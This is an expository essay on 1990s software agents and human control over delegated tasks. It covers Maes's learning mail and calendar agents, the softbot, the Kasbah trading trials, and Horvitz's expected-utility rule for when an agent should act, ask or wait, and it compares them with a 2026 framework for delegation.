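# Delegating tasks to software agents and keeping people in charge: the arguments of the 1990s

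## What a software agent was in the 1990s

In the 1990s, a "software agent" meant a computer program that acts on a user's behalf and on its own initiative while the user does other things. It might sort incoming mail, find an hour when five people are all free, or search a network for articles on a subject the user follows. Researchers in artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers and how to design for them) built many such programs during the decade. A user delegates a task to the agent and judges the result instead of carrying out each step. This saves effort, but the user gives up some knowledge of how the work is done and some control over it. Researchers mostly argued about whether the saved effort was worth these losses and how to improve the balance.

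Unlike an agent, an ordinary program of the time, such as a spreadsheet or a word processor, waited for a command, carried it out and waited again. MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers*, published in August 1995, described an almost one-to-one match between the user's mouse clicks and the computer's actions. Working this way becomes tiresome as the number of actions grows, but users know what the computer did because they started every action themselves.

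### Sorting mail, by hand and by agent

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for a style of interface that was already succeeding. He listed its features in a public debate with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, published as Shneiderman and Maes (1997), *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*. The user points at things to select them, works in quick, small, reversible steps, and sees each result immediately, which for Shneiderman meant within a tenth of a second.

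To sort mail by direct manipulation, the user opens the inbox, reads a message from a mailing list, drags it to that list's folder and sees it appear there. If it goes to the wrong folder, the user can drag it back. Messages move only when the user moves them, so the user knows where they are. But the user has to repeat the same steps for every message from the list.

Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, called the alternative "indirect management", a phrase they took from the computer scientist Alan Kay. Under this arrangement, the person and the program cooperate, and both start exchanges, watch for events and perform tasks. Their model was a personal assistant who works alongside the user. The mail agent they built records what the user does with each message. Once the record shows that the user nearly always puts messages from one list into one folder, the agent offers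 to file the next one there. The user can accept the offer, do something else, or let the agent file such messages without asking. In that last case, the user supervises the filing instead of doing it, and a message can turn up in a folder where the user never put it.

One program can use both styles. Maes and Kozierok's mail program had its own direct manipulation interface, and the agent worked on top of it.

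There were three ways for an agent to find out where a message should go. In *Intelligent Software*, a 1995 article for *Scientific American*, Maes illustrated all three with the same task: sending an administrative assistant a copy of every message that contains the word "meeting".

- The user writes a rule. An executive tells the mail program to forward anything with that word in it, and the program does so from then on.
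- Programmers supply knowledge. They tell the program that people may have assistants, that this user's assistant is George, that an assistant should know the boss's schedule, and that a message containing "meeting" may be about scheduling. The program then deduces that George should get a copy.
- The program learns. It observes that the user always forwards such messages and offers to take over.

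Maes favoured the third and objected to the other two on practical grounds. Maes and Kozierok argued that a user who relies on rules has to notice that a rule would help, decide to write one, express it in an abstract language and revise it whenever working habits change. Built-in knowledge spares the user this work, but programmers must enter a great deal of it and can reuse little of it for the next application. This knowledge also stays fixed, however much the user's habits differ from what the programmers assumed.

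Learning also requires certain conditions, according to Maes and Kozierok. The user must do the same things repeatedly, or there is no pattern to find. Users must differ from one another, because if everyone files mail the same way, a programmer can code that rule once and probably get a better result.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of a software agent is much older than the programs of the 1990s. In the late 1950s John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed an "advice taker", a program that would accept statements about the world and about what someone wanted, and deduce what to do. In *Alan Kay interviewed for the TV series* (The Machine that Changed the World, 1990), Kay described it as an intelligent agent. He credited the word "agent" to Oliver Selfridge, a colleague of McCarthy's at MIT.

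Kay had done as much as anyone to create the other style. At Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in the 1970s, he developed the graphical interface of icons, menus and overlapping windows that the Macintosh later made familiar. Kay (1989), in *User Interface*, recalled that an earlier machine of his already had a pointing device, several windows and something like icons, but that it repelled its intended users. His group at Xerox needed about five years, and experiments with hundreds of users, to reach a practical design that worked. Maes and Kozierok took the phrase "indirect management" from the same essay. Parry, in a recent blog post, *Manipulation versus management, tools versus agents*, summarises Kay's contrast between two ways people have extended their reach. One is using tools, which they handle directly and which respond at once, and the other is management, which means persuading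 others to work towards their goals. An agent would be a program in the role that other people had filled for most of history.

Maes and Kozierok traced the use of agents in interfaces to Kay and to Nicholas Negroponte, who wrote about the possibility in 1970 and later co-founded the Media Lab. Apple brought the idea to the public in 1987 with a video about an imaginary product, the Knowledge Navigator. In the video, a program that appears on a computer screen as a man in a bow tie tells a professor about his messages and appointments. By 1991 Hewlett-Packard, Digital and a Japanese project called FRIEND21 had also made films showing agents in future interfaces. Maes and Kozierok thought the available techniques were still far from producing the human-like exchanges in these videos, and the agents that laboratories went on to build looked very little like the one in Apple's video.

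At the Media Lab, Maes's group built programs that learn a user's habits. At the University of Washington, Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld instead built a program that accepts a goal. In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (1994), they called it a softbot, short for "software robot". The user fills in a form describing the result they want, and the softbot works out which commands will achieve it.

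In one example, a user asks the softbot to send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU (Carnegie Mellon University). The softbot first has to work out who Mitchell is. Its records are incomplete, so even if they contain only one Mitchell at CMU, it runs a command that lists everyone there with that name. If there are several, it asks the user to choose. It then looks for an e-mail address, using a directory service that requires the person's institution. When the softbot doesn't know someone's institution, it makes finding it a subgoal. It can search bibliographic databases for a technical report by that person, which will name the institution. If one method fails, for instance because a network link is down, it goes back and tries another. A programmer writing an ordinary script would have had to anticipate each of these situations.

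A human assistant might guess which Mitchell was meant because one of them had written that morning. Etzioni and Weld said that their framework allowed for such inferences but that their program did not yet make them. For each network service the softbot used, someone also had to write out by hand what the service required and what it did.

### Four marks and two meanings

By the time of the 1997 debate, Maes distinguished software agents from other software by four traits. An agent is personalized, meaning that it holds information about one user's habits, preferences and interests. It is proactive, so it can take a step or point something out without being asked. It is long-lived and keeps running while the user does other things. It is also adaptive, following the user's interests as they change. She chose the word "agent" for its everyday meaning and gave the example of a travel agent,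 who buys a ticket based on what he knows about the customer. She avoided "intelligent agent" and "autonomous agent" because she thought those terms caused even more trouble.

Few programs of the period had all four marks. A mail rule runs for years without a reminder, but it never changes unless its owner rewrites it. The softbot, as Etzioni and Weld described it, planned its own steps but did not study its user's tastes. Agents in Kasbah, an electronic marketplace from Maes's own laboratory, did not study their users' habits either. A student who wanted to sell a U2 album could tell a Kasbah agent to ask $12, accept no less than $9, take up to two months, and hold out on price until near the end. The agent then bargained with other people's agents on its own. The student had delegated the sale, but the agent worked only from instructions. The four marks describe what the Media Lab was aiming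 at, but they are too strict as a test of what counts as an agent. The looser idea of a program that acts for someone without being asked at each step covers the cases people argued about.

The word "agent" caused a further confusion, which Thomas Erickson, an interface designer at Apple, sorted out in *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*. He describes a Saturday evening in an Apple building when an energy management system switched off the lights, as it did outside working hours. A six-year-old girl asked who had done it. Her father said the computer had. She thought about this and asked whether he had done it.

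The lighting system had what Erickson calls adaptive functionality, though it had no face, name or voice. A program with adaptive functionality notices an event, interprets it by a set of rules, and responds by acting or by changing its own rules. This is one of the two things people meant by "agent". The other is what he calls the agent metaphor, in which a program appears to the user as a living being, usually a person, as in Apple's video.

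His example of how the two can be separated is a program that schedules meetings. It has rules about its user's time, duties and priorities, and it applies them to requests from other people. A designer could present it as an electronic secretary who receives and answers the requests, or equally well as a calendar that other people can open. Someone who wants a meeting opens the calendar, sees some free slots and takes one. Both designs use the same rules, but in the calendar their only visible effect is which slots each visitor sees.

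Erickson wanted to separate the two meanings of "agent" because they cause different problems. A human face on the screen leads people to expect human abilities. A program that acts unasked can leave people unable to understand, control or predict it, even if it has no face. Maes's work supports his view that the face is optional. In her 1995 article she expected agents to appear as "living" entities with animated expressions, but two years later she agreed with Shneiderman that the agents in the most successful interfaces so far had been mostly invisible. The agents in her 1993 prototypes were already close to invisible, appearing only as a small cartoon face in a corner of the screen that looked alert, unsure or pleased depending on what the program was doing. The arguments about delegation mostly concern adaptive functionality, whatever it looks like.

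### What the programs did

The working agents of the mid-1990s filtered mail, proposed meetings and suggested things to read. MIT News described several from Maes's group. Maxims worked with Eudora, a popular mail program, and showed in an extra column what it would do with each message, such as archive, forward or delete it. A calendar agent looked for times when everyone in a meeting was free. NewT searched Usenet, a network of public discussion groups, for articles like those its user had read before. Webhound recommended web pages that users with similar tastes had liked. Another Media Lab program, Letizia, followed the links on the page its user was reading and pointed out any that led to a subject the user often read about.

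Maes and Kozierok wrote their own mail and calendar software because that made it easier to connect an agent, and they chose by hand which features of a message the agent would record. When they published, they had tested both agents on simulated users and had only begun to try the calendar agent on people in their own office. Maes wrote in 1995 that the agents then on sale "barely justify the name", because they typically did no more than follow their owners' rules. Each useful agent was competent in only one area. Most mistakes did little harm, such as suggesting a dull article or putting a message in the wrong folder. An error might do more harm with Kasbah, which could commit its user to a sale, or the softbot, which could issue commands that altered files.

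Parry looks back at Kay's essay as a daily user of AI assistants, whereas Maes had a few prototypes to show. Parry thinks people are still trying to solve the problem Kay described.

In 1997 Maes gave her own version of that problem, saying that users must be able to turn over control of tasks but must "never feel out of control". Feeling in control is not the same as being in control, and much of the decade's research and argument was about the difference. When is a task worth handing over, given what the program knows and how much harm a mistake could do? What does a person stop noticing once a program does the work? And what keeps that person in charge of a program that acts without waiting to be told?

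## When a person should hand over a task

Maes argued that people would have to delegate because their workload was outgrowing their attention. In 1995 she contrasted limited human attention spans with increasingly complex collections of software and data. In a debate with Shneiderman published in 1997, she described how computing had changed over twenty years. Earlier, one person had typically used one computer, and every file was where that person had put it. By 1997 computers were increasingly connected to a network that many other people kept changing, so a document could be there one day and gone the next. Most users had once been professionals, but the market was moving to consumers who could not program a video recorder. People were also using computers for more and more tasks.

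Maes said that a person has to delegate when the load gets too high. She compared this to handing students or a personal assistant work that the person could do but has no time for. She argued that direct manipulation can't relieve the load because the user still has to start and check every task. She had made that point in a 1994 article, *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, which Elon University quotes in a collection of predictions from the period.

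In a 1995 remark in the Elon University collection, Maes said that agents will always make mistakes and that no other person or program does a task quite the way the person delegating it wants. She thought the time saved by delegating was worth some loss of accuracy.

In the debate she also gave a reason unrelated to overload. Even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she wouldn't use it, because she doesn't want to bother with cars. She tells a mechanic what to fix and doesn't know how he does it. She gives up control over the details but keeps the right to a more or less satisfactory result. She also never learns about cars, which she thought was no problem as long as she could always call a mechanic.

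A questioner then asked about medical systems and cockpits. Maes replied that she worked on applications in which errors do little harm. If an agent suggests a web page that its user doesn't care about, the user loses a few seconds. She had chosen such tasks because she believed it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. Her case for delegation therefore covered many everyday tasks, but not those where a mistake could hurt someone.

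The argument is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out the work of delegating. Handing over a task saves time only if instructing the agent and checking its results take less time than doing the task. An agent that files sixty messages a day saves its owner very little time if the owner then opens every folder to see where they went. Overloaded people need relief, but whether an agent provides it depends on how much supervision it needs and whether they are willing to hand over the task at all.

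### Why people avoid delegating

In *Delegating to software agents*, Lewis and Milewski (1997) noted that people find delegation difficult and often avoid it. They considered the move from tools to agents a dramatic change because computer users would have to make a habit of delegating, which many people avoid doing with other people. They wanted designers of agents to overcome the known drawbacks of delegation, and advised them to treat management science and organizational psychology as no less relevant than traditional human factors research.

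If they are right, overload alone won't make people delegate. An overworked computer user may go on sorting mail by hand, just as an overworked manager with a good assistant may still do everything personally.

Management research helps to explain why. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses this research to build a framework for delegating to present-day AI agents. Several of the ideas it borrows apply equally well to the mail and shopping agents of the 1990s.

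The span of control is the number of workers a manager can effectively oversee. It varies with the goal, the field and how much accuracy matters. For agents, it is the number of programs one person can watch without tiring or missing too many errors. This limit matters for Maes's argument because every agent that takes over a task also gives its owner something to oversee.

Transaction cost economics compares doing work inside a firm with contracting it out, counting the costs of negotiation, monitoring and uncertainty on each side. Tomašev and colleagues infer that AI agents will often be cheap to use for routine work that is easy to monitor. For high-stakes work in critical fields, the cost of rigorous checking may make a human the cheaper choice. This is a second reason for Maes's restriction. She avoided tasks where errors would be costly because agents make mistakes, and guarding against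 those mistakes can also use up whatever the agent saves.

Another borrowed idea, the "authority gradient," comes from aviation. It is a gap in experience or rank wide enough to hinder communication. The senior person overestimates what the junior one knows and gives incomplete instructions, and the junior one doesn't object. A user instructing a 1990s agent faced a steep gradient because the agent lacked nearly all the background knowledge a human assistant would have and couldn't detect that an instruction was incomplete.

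Economists also study the principal-agent problem, in which the person who takes on a task has their own motives and may hide information or neglect the work. A mail agent has no such motives, but it can still act on an incomplete version of what its owner wanted. Kasbah is a clear example of this problem.

### Selling a CD through Kasbah

In Maes's example, an agent has two months to sell a U2 album. It starts at $12 and may go down to $9, with most of the price cut coming near the end. *Kasbah*, Chavez and Maes's 1996 design paper, explained how such an agent works.

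The album's owner makes the decisions about value: what to sell, the hoped-for price, the lowest acceptable price and the deadline. The owner also chooses whether the price falls between the two limits along a linear, quadratic or cubic curve. Chavez and Maes showed these curves as drawings, and a simple formula fits them. On day *t* of a sixty-day sale, the asking price is 12 − 3 × (*t*/60)ⁿ dollars, where *n* is 1, 2 or 3. In a later version of Kasbah, the three settings were called "anxious", "cool-headed" and "greedy".

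| Day | Anxious (*n* = 1) | Cool-headed (*n* = 2) | Greedy (*n* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12.00 | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| 30 | $10.50 | $11.25 | $11.63 |
| 45 | $9.75 | $10.31 | $10.73 |
| 54 | $9.30 | $9.57 | $9.81 |
| 60 | $9.00 | $9.00 | $9.00 |

An owner who wants a tough negotiator picks the cubic curve. With six days left, the agent is still asking $9.81.

The selling agent handles the negotiation. The marketplace sends it a list of all the agents trying to buy such a CD, and it contacts each of them once per round. It starts with any it has never contacted, then contacts the rest, beginning with whichever last gave the highest price. It offers the CD at the current asking price. If the buying agent refuses, the selling agent requests that agent's price, records it and moves on. It accepts the first offer that meets its asking price.

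The owner doesn't see the agent negotiate, but can read its log of every offer and reply and change the prices at any time. In Kasbah, the owner can also use a setting on a form to require the agent to get approval before it closes a deal, whereas Maes's learning agents asked or acted depending on how confident they were. The log doesn't show how high a buyer would eventually have gone, because other agents reveal only the price they would pay at that moment. It also won't show that somebody else's copy has just sold for $11, because no agent can overhear two others.

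The log that Chavez and Maes printed from a short test with playing cards shows how an agent can obey every instruction and still serve its owner badly. One agent had just under four minutes to sell the ace of spades, and its asking price fell on a schedule from 100 toward a minimum of 50. After 77 seconds a buying agent offered 81, which the seller refused because it was asking 83. Nineteen seconds later the seller's price had dropped to 79, so it offered the card to the same buyer at that price, and the buyer accepted. The buyer's price was rising on a schedule too, and by then it would have paid about 83. A human seller who had just turned down 81 would have gone back and asked for at least that much.

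The mistake shows up only in the log. An owner who checked just the result would have found nothing wrong, since 79 is well above 50.

### What happened when people used it

Chavez and Maes then had people trade playing cards through agents, using play money and trying to build the best poker hand. Participants enjoyed it, but Chavez and Maes warned against concluding that anyone would trust Kasbah with real goods and money. Most participants knew in detail how the agents worked, but they were still disappointed when an agent took an acceptable offer while a better one was available.

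Participants also disliked having to give such precise instructions. People selling a house tell the estate agent that it is taking a long time to sell and leave the pricing to the agent. They don't, as Chavez and Maes put it, tell the agent to switch from a cubic price curve to a linear one. Many participants would have preferred the software agent to choose the opening price too, based on what comparable items were selling for. Chavez and Maes concluded that users wanted smarter agents.

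*A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, reports the results of a later, larger trial, held at a Media Lab symposium on 30 October 1996. Each of the 171 guests received three objects and 50 units of play money. The money had some value because guests could buy wine at the end of the day for 70 units a bottle. They created agents at 20 kiosks to trade nine kinds of goods, such as mugs, cameras and boxes of chocolates. Each guest carried a pager that gave the buyer and the price whenever one of their agents closed a deal.

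In six hours the participants created 625 agents, and 510 of them (about 82 percent) made deals. The organisers probably raised that rate by adding agents shortly before closing to clear the remaining goods. Users seemed to have little trouble understanding what their agents were doing. Some created three agents with different strategies to sell the same thing, to test whether each behaved as described.

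However, users did not leave the agents alone. They changed or deleted agents 6.5 times on average, and some skipped symposium sessions to stand at the kiosks and follow every move. Pager messages prompted some of this by suggesting new price limits to owners whose agents seemed unlikely to make a deal. The trial was also a game and a novelty, so it can't show how closely people would watch an agent that had been selling their old CDs for a month. Still, it gives no evidence that the agents saved users any attention, which was Maes's main reason for building them.

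This intervention also blurred the comparison between strategies. Among agents buying mugs, the anxious ones paid about 45 on average and the frugal ones about 25, as expected from their price curves. Of the anxious agents, 90 percent made a deal, against 65 percent of the frugal ones. For most other goods, though, the frugal agents succeeded most often. Chavez and colleagues thought this might be because owners kept adjusting the prices by hand.

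Owners sometimes had information that their agents could not get. During the day a participant spread a rumour that everyone would get a free watch. People rushed to change the prices on their watch-buying agents, and the price of watches collapsed, then recovered when the rumour proved false. An agent's price depended only on the time and on what its owner had entered, so no agent could react to the rumour on its own. Human intervention brought in new information but also let a false rumour move the market.

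Several participants bought more than they could pay for. Some had misunderstood how their agents negotiated, some couldn't sell their own goods fast enough, and some assumed they could buy on credit. But the design made overspending easy, because each agent had a price limit for one item and no information about its owner's total funds. Someone with 50 units could create three buying agents, allow each to spend 40, and end up owing 120 even though every agent had followed its instructions. The team had considered linking agents so that when one made a purchase the others would stop, but left this out because they thought it would take too long to teach.

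The two trials seem to disagree about how clever an agent should be. The card players wanted agents that reasoned more like people. But early tests before the symposium had suggested that users felt uneasy about handing a sale to an agent whose behaviour was complex and hard to predict, so the team simplified the agents. They came to believe that user acceptance, more than the state of AI, limits how sophisticated a trading agent can be, particularly when the agent has the authority to complete a deal. At the symposium an accepted offer bound both agents, whereas the 1996 design let the owner approve a deal first. People may welcome a clever agent that makes proposals but prefer a simple one when it can commit them to a deal, though the trials did not test this directly.

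Some faults can be fixed without making an agent harder to predict. In the symposium version, a selling agent first asked the most promising buyer what it would pay. If the answer was above the seller's own price, the seller asked for the higher amount. With that rule, the ace of spades would have sold for about 83.

The group next planned a marketplace for all of MIT, which became the subject of a master's thesis, *Kasbah@MIT* (Smith, 1998). At the symposium, a staffed desk had completed the exchange whenever one party failed to turn up. The campus version would have no such desk, so a seller's agent could make a good deal with a buyer who never came to collect. Chavez and colleagues planned to let users report people who broke their agents' deals, and to let users bar their own agents from dealing with anyone below a chosen level of trust.

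### Criteria from 2026

Maes's rule was to delegate a task when the user is overloaded and an error would do little harm. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that should affect whether and how to delegate it: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality and subjectivity. Their framework is useful here because it separates considerations that Maes's rule combines. However, it is a proposal with no experiment behind it, not even a modest user trial like Kasbah's. *AESP* (2026), which proposes a technical protocol for AI agents acting on people's behalf, calls the framework conceptual and notes that it leaves implementation open.

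"Criticality", meaning how serious a failure would be, comes closest to Maes's idea of an error that does little harm. The framework treats reversibility separately. It recommends stricter controls on sending an e-mail than on drafting one, because sending can't be undone. One of Maes's own examples shows why reversibility matters. If an agent forwards every message containing the word "meeting" to an assistant, most of its errors will do little harm. But if it forwards a message about a confidential meeting on the assistant's job, the user can't take it back.

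Verifiability means how much effort and how many resources it takes to check the result. Checking that the CD sold for at least $9 takes a moment. Finding out whether $9.81 was the best price anyone would have paid is much harder, and a poor sale can pass the easy test, as in the playing-card log. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish monitoring the outcome from monitoring the process. Monitoring the process takes more resources, but they consider it essential when a task is long, critical or sensitive to how the agent does it. They also propose delegating a task only when someone can verify its outcome precisely, and otherwise breaking it into smaller pieces until each one can be checked.

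That rule suits programming, where tests can check each piece, better than the recommendations Maes's group worked on. No test can show that an article is interesting. For such subjective tasks, under the framework, a person should define success and give feedback repeatedly. Maes's learning agents already relied on their users' reactions in a similar way.

The framework also includes the work that her overload argument left out. "Delegation overhead" is the total work of negotiating, drawing up terms and verifying the result. If a task is short, predictable and unimportant enough, the overhead isn't worthwhile and the delegator should simply do the task. Filing one message is such a task, but delegating the filing of every message from one mailing list for a year may be worthwhile, because the user gives the instruction once and the agent applies it hundreds of times. Repetition, which Maes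 and Kozierok's agent needed in order to learn, also spreads the work of setting up an agent over many uses.

How much freedom to give an agent is a separate decision from whether to delegate. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish "atomic execution", in which an agent follows strict specifications for a narrow task, from open-ended delegation, in which it may break up an objective and choose its own intermediate goals. They cite Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who were writing about delegation in 1998, for this concept and for the idea that autonomy ranges from a tool through an assistant and a collaborator to a system with little oversight. Kasbah's agents had little freedom, since they applied a fixed procedure to numbers their owners supplied. Etzioni and Weld's softbot had more freedom because it planned its own steps, so its designers had to consider limits within the planner.

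Agents that delegate to other agents raise a problem that the programs of the 1990s hardly dealt with. Maes expected disputes over who is responsible when an agent buys something its owner doesn't want. She argued in the debate that people should take responsibility for their agents, as they would for any software running on their behalf. This is reasonable for someone with one Kasbah agent and a readable log, but much less so when the agent passes part of the job to another agent, which passes it on again, and the user can't realistically audit the last one in the chain. Tomašev and colleagues propose fixed points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the user to renew its authority.

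They also disagree with Maes about what a person can safely forget. She was content never to learn about cars, but they warn that people who stop doing a task may lose the ability to judge whether someone else has done it well. Losing that ability matters little to a car owner, since the car either runs or doesn't, but for someone who must approve an agent's work, it weakens the check that made delegation acceptable. To maintain people's skills, they suggest occasionally giving them work that an agent could have done.

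Asking for approval more often doesn't solve this, because each request also takes attention. Overseers who receive too many requests may start approving them without checking them properly. Tomašev and colleagues compare this risk to the fatigue of people who hear constant false alarms. They would let an agent continue without interruption when the stakes or the uncertainty are low, and have it demand a person's attention when it is unsure or encounters something unexpected.

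## When the agent should act, ask or wait

Each time a new case comes up, an agent that has taken over a task can act, ask its user first, or wait and leave the case to the user. If it acts too readily, it makes mistakes, and if it asks too often, it uses up the attention it was supposed to save. Researchers of the 1990s developed two main methods for choosing. At the Media Lab, Robyn Kozierok and Maes built agents that compare each new case with what the user did in similar past cases. At Microsoft Research, Eric Horvitz built an agent that estimates the probability that the user wants something done and uses it to weigh the benefit of a right action against the harm of a wrong one.

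### Acting on the nearest past cases

*A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) described the first method for a calendar, and the mail agent of Maes and Kozierok uses the same algorithm. The agent stores every situation it observes and the action the user took. For mail, a situation is a list of features such as the sender, the recipients, the keywords in the subject line, and whether the user has read or answered the message. The calendar agent recorded 32 features, covering the meeting, any meetings it conflicted with, and the user's schedule for that day and week.

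When a new message arrives, the agent measures how far it is from each stored one:

distance = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*f*ₖ

Each *f* is how much the two messages differ in one feature, and each *w* is the weight of that feature. The agent works out both from its own records. Two senders count as close if the user has usually treated their messages the same way. A feature gets a large weight if its value in the new message has been a good guide to what the user does. For instance, if messages sent to one mailing list have nearly always gone into one folder, the list's address gets a large weight.

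The agent then takes the nearest stored cases, five in the calendar experiment. It uses their distances to score each action that occurs among them, and predicts the action with the highest score. It also computes how confident it is in the prediction:

confidence = [1 − (*d*₁/*n*₁) ÷ (*d*₂/*n*₂)] × (*n*₁ + *n*₂)/5

Here *d*₁ is the distance to the nearest case in which the user took the predicted action, and *n*₁ is the number of such cases, among the five, that lie within a fixed limit (12.0 for the calendar agent). The values *d*₂ and *n*₂ are the same quantities for cases in which the user did something else. If the result is negative, the agent sets its confidence to zero. Confidence rises when the supporting cases are close and numerous and the contrary ones are distant. It falls when few of the five cases are within the limit, as happens when the agent has little experience.

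Suppose a user files most messages from a mailing list in one folder. The distances below are invented to show how the formula works.

| New message | Nearby cases the user filed | Nearby cases the user treated differently | Confidence that the user will file it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list's weekly digest | 4, the nearest at distance 2 | 1, at distance 5 | 0.90 |
| A list member's answer to the user's own question | 3, the nearest at distance 4 | 1, at distance 6 | 0.62 |
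| A note from a stranger who mentions the list | 1, at distance 8 | 1, at distance 10 | 0.08 |

For the digest, the calculation is [1 − (2/4) ÷ (5/1)] × 5/5 = 0.90.

The agent's next step depends on two confidence thresholds. If its confidence is below the "tell-me" threshold, the agent stays silent. If its confidence is between that and the higher "do-it" threshold, it suggests the action and the user accepts or ignores the suggestion. Above the do-it threshold, it acts without asking and lists the action in a report that the user can call up. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, the agent would file the digest, offer to file the answer and leave the stranger's note alone. Users set both thresholds for each kind of action, and Maes and Kozierok suggested a higher do-it threshold for actions that are harder to reverse. A calendar user could add a further condition, such as letting the agent reply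 without asking only when the meeting is at least a certain time away.

Kozierok and Maes tested seven calendar agents on several months of invented meetings for a made-up research group of a professor, her director and six students, most of them modelled on real people. They gave each person a timetable and preferred meeting times, and worked out how that person would answer each invitation. Each agent's first five predictions were essentially random, but wrong predictions then became much rarer. Most of the correct predictions came with high confidence and almost all of the incorrect ones with low confidence. One agent's task was easier because its user disliked regular weekly meetings, which gave it many separate but similar requests to learn from.

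This is good evidence that the algorithm can find habits when they exist, but weaker evidence about people, because the invented users kept to the habits the researchers had given them. Maes and Kozierok expected the inconsistencies of real users to slow the agents down.

A team at Carnegie Mellon University that included Tom Mitchell was building a calendar assistant during the same period. It predicted a meeting's location, length and day of the week using two competing learning methods, a decision tree and a neural network. Kozierok and Maes wrote that the team's results showed that learning assistants often did better than hand-coded systems. They thought their own agent had one advantage because it estimated the quality of each suggestion. Without such an estimate, a program has no basis for deciding which predictions to act on and which only to suggest.

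### Whether watching an agent justifies trusting it

Maes thought it was an advantage that her agents started out knowing almost nothing. Shneiderman had argued that a sophisticated agent would make its user feel a loss of control and understanding. Maes and Kozierok agreed that this would probably happen with an agent highly capable and independent from the start. An agent that improves slowly gives its user time to learn how it makes decisions. The user sees which predictions are right and can hand over one kind of decision, several or none.

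The agent can also justify a suggestion by showing the user a similar message and what the user did with it, because it keeps individual cases instead of reducing them to rules. In a 1995 book quoted by Elon University, the MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle wrote that Maes believed trust grows fastest when agents can communicate the basis for their decisions.

The other ways of building an agent offered less of this. Brandeis University's *Agents*, a set of lecture notes on Maes's 1994 article, points out that users who write their own rules have to trust their own programming skill. If someone else supplies the agent's knowledge, users may not know how the agent works or what its limits are.

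Watching an agent is a reasonable way to learn how it handles common cases, but ruling out occasional errors takes a long record. An agent that makes a mistake once in 17 cases still has about a 5 percent chance of getting fifty in a row right, if its errors are independent. Someone who receives sixty messages a day could see no mistakes for most of a day, let the agent take over the filing, and then have three or four messages a day put in the wrong folder.

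Rare cases are a harder problem when they look like common ones. If a message resembles nothing in memory, the formula gives a low confidence and the agent rightly stays silent. But suppose the organiser of the mailing list uses it once to warn members that their accounts will close unless they reply by Friday. If the sender, recipients and subject line look like those of a hundred digests, the agent will be very confident and will file the warning, because it can't detect differences in features it doesn't record. The user trusts the agent because it handled the digests well, but that is no guide to how it will handle the warning.

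Maes and Kozierok let users teach the agent about cases it had not yet encountered. A user could make up a message with only the sender filled in and drag it to a folder, and the agent would treat it as an example. This works only if the user foresees the case. By 1994 Maes had also proposed that agents ask other users' agents for advice, which would help a new agent with no cases of its own, but only if another agent had already encountered the case.

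Users' habits also change. Maes and Kozierok's agent deleted its oldest example whenever its memory was full, so old habits kept influencing its predictions until newer examples replaced them. Kozierok and Maes saw that this would cause trouble at a university, where timetables change often, and planned to let users tell the agent which parts of their recent behaviour would be a poor guide to the future. This would work only if users remembered to do it, and one of Maes's objections to hand-written rules was that users had to keep the agent up to date.

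Finally, users had little information for setting the thresholds. The formula computes confidence from distances and counts, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the agent is right nine times out of ten. Only experience shows how often predictions with that score turn out right. Kozierok and Maes therefore intended to show each user a graph of the agent's past predictions, so that the user could set the thresholds where the right and wrong ones separated. This is better than guessing, but with only a few dozen predictions on the graph, one or two errors can decide where the do-it threshold goes. The graph also doesn't show how much each error would matter. Maes and Kozierok sensibly advised setting a higher threshold for actions that are hard to reverse, but users still had to guess how much higher.

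### Weighing a right action against a wrong one

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) offered a way to calculate whether an agent should act, ask or wait. Its author, Eric Horvitz, wanted to combine automated help with direct manipulation. He listed poor guesses about users' goals, too little attention to costs and benefits, and bad timing among the key problems with existing agents. His test program, LookOut, ran on top of Microsoft's Outlook mail and calendar software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to look at the calendar or schedule an appointment. If it went ahead, it searched the text for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct or save.

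Call the probability that the user wants the action *p*. There are four possible outcomes, since the program either acts or doesn't, and the user either wants the action or doesn't. Horvitz assigned each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. The expected utility of acting is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

acting: *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)

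waiting: *p* × *u*(wait, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(wait, unwanted)

The program should act when the first quantity is larger. Only two differences affect the comparison. Let *a* be the gain from acting when the user wants the action, which is *u*(act, wanted) − *u*(wait, wanted). Let *b* be the loss from acting when the user doesn't, which is *u*(wait, unwanted) − *u*(act, unwanted). Acting and waiting are equally good when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

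*p* × *a* = (1 − *p*) × *b*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p*\* = *b*/(*a* + *b*)

Suppose a ready-made appointment is worth 0.6 to a user who wants one, and an unwanted calendar window is a loss of 0.8 because it covers the message. The threshold is 0.8/1.4, or 0.57. If the program calculates a 70 percent chance that the user wants the appointment, it should act, because the expected gain of 0.42 exceeds the expected loss of 0.24. Now suppose the program would also send an acceptance to a client, which the user would have to retract with an apology if it was unwanted. If this raises the loss to 3.8 and the gain stays at 0.6, the threshold becomes 3.8/4.4, or 0.86. At 70 percent the program should now wait, because the expected loss is 1.14. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so a gain of 0.15 and a loss of 0.95 on Horvitz's scale from zero to one would give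 the same threshold.

The threshold can also change during the day. Horvitz noted that an unwanted window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold, and less harm on a larger screen, which lowers it. The threshold also falls when the user is in a hurry, because missing a chance to help then does more harm.

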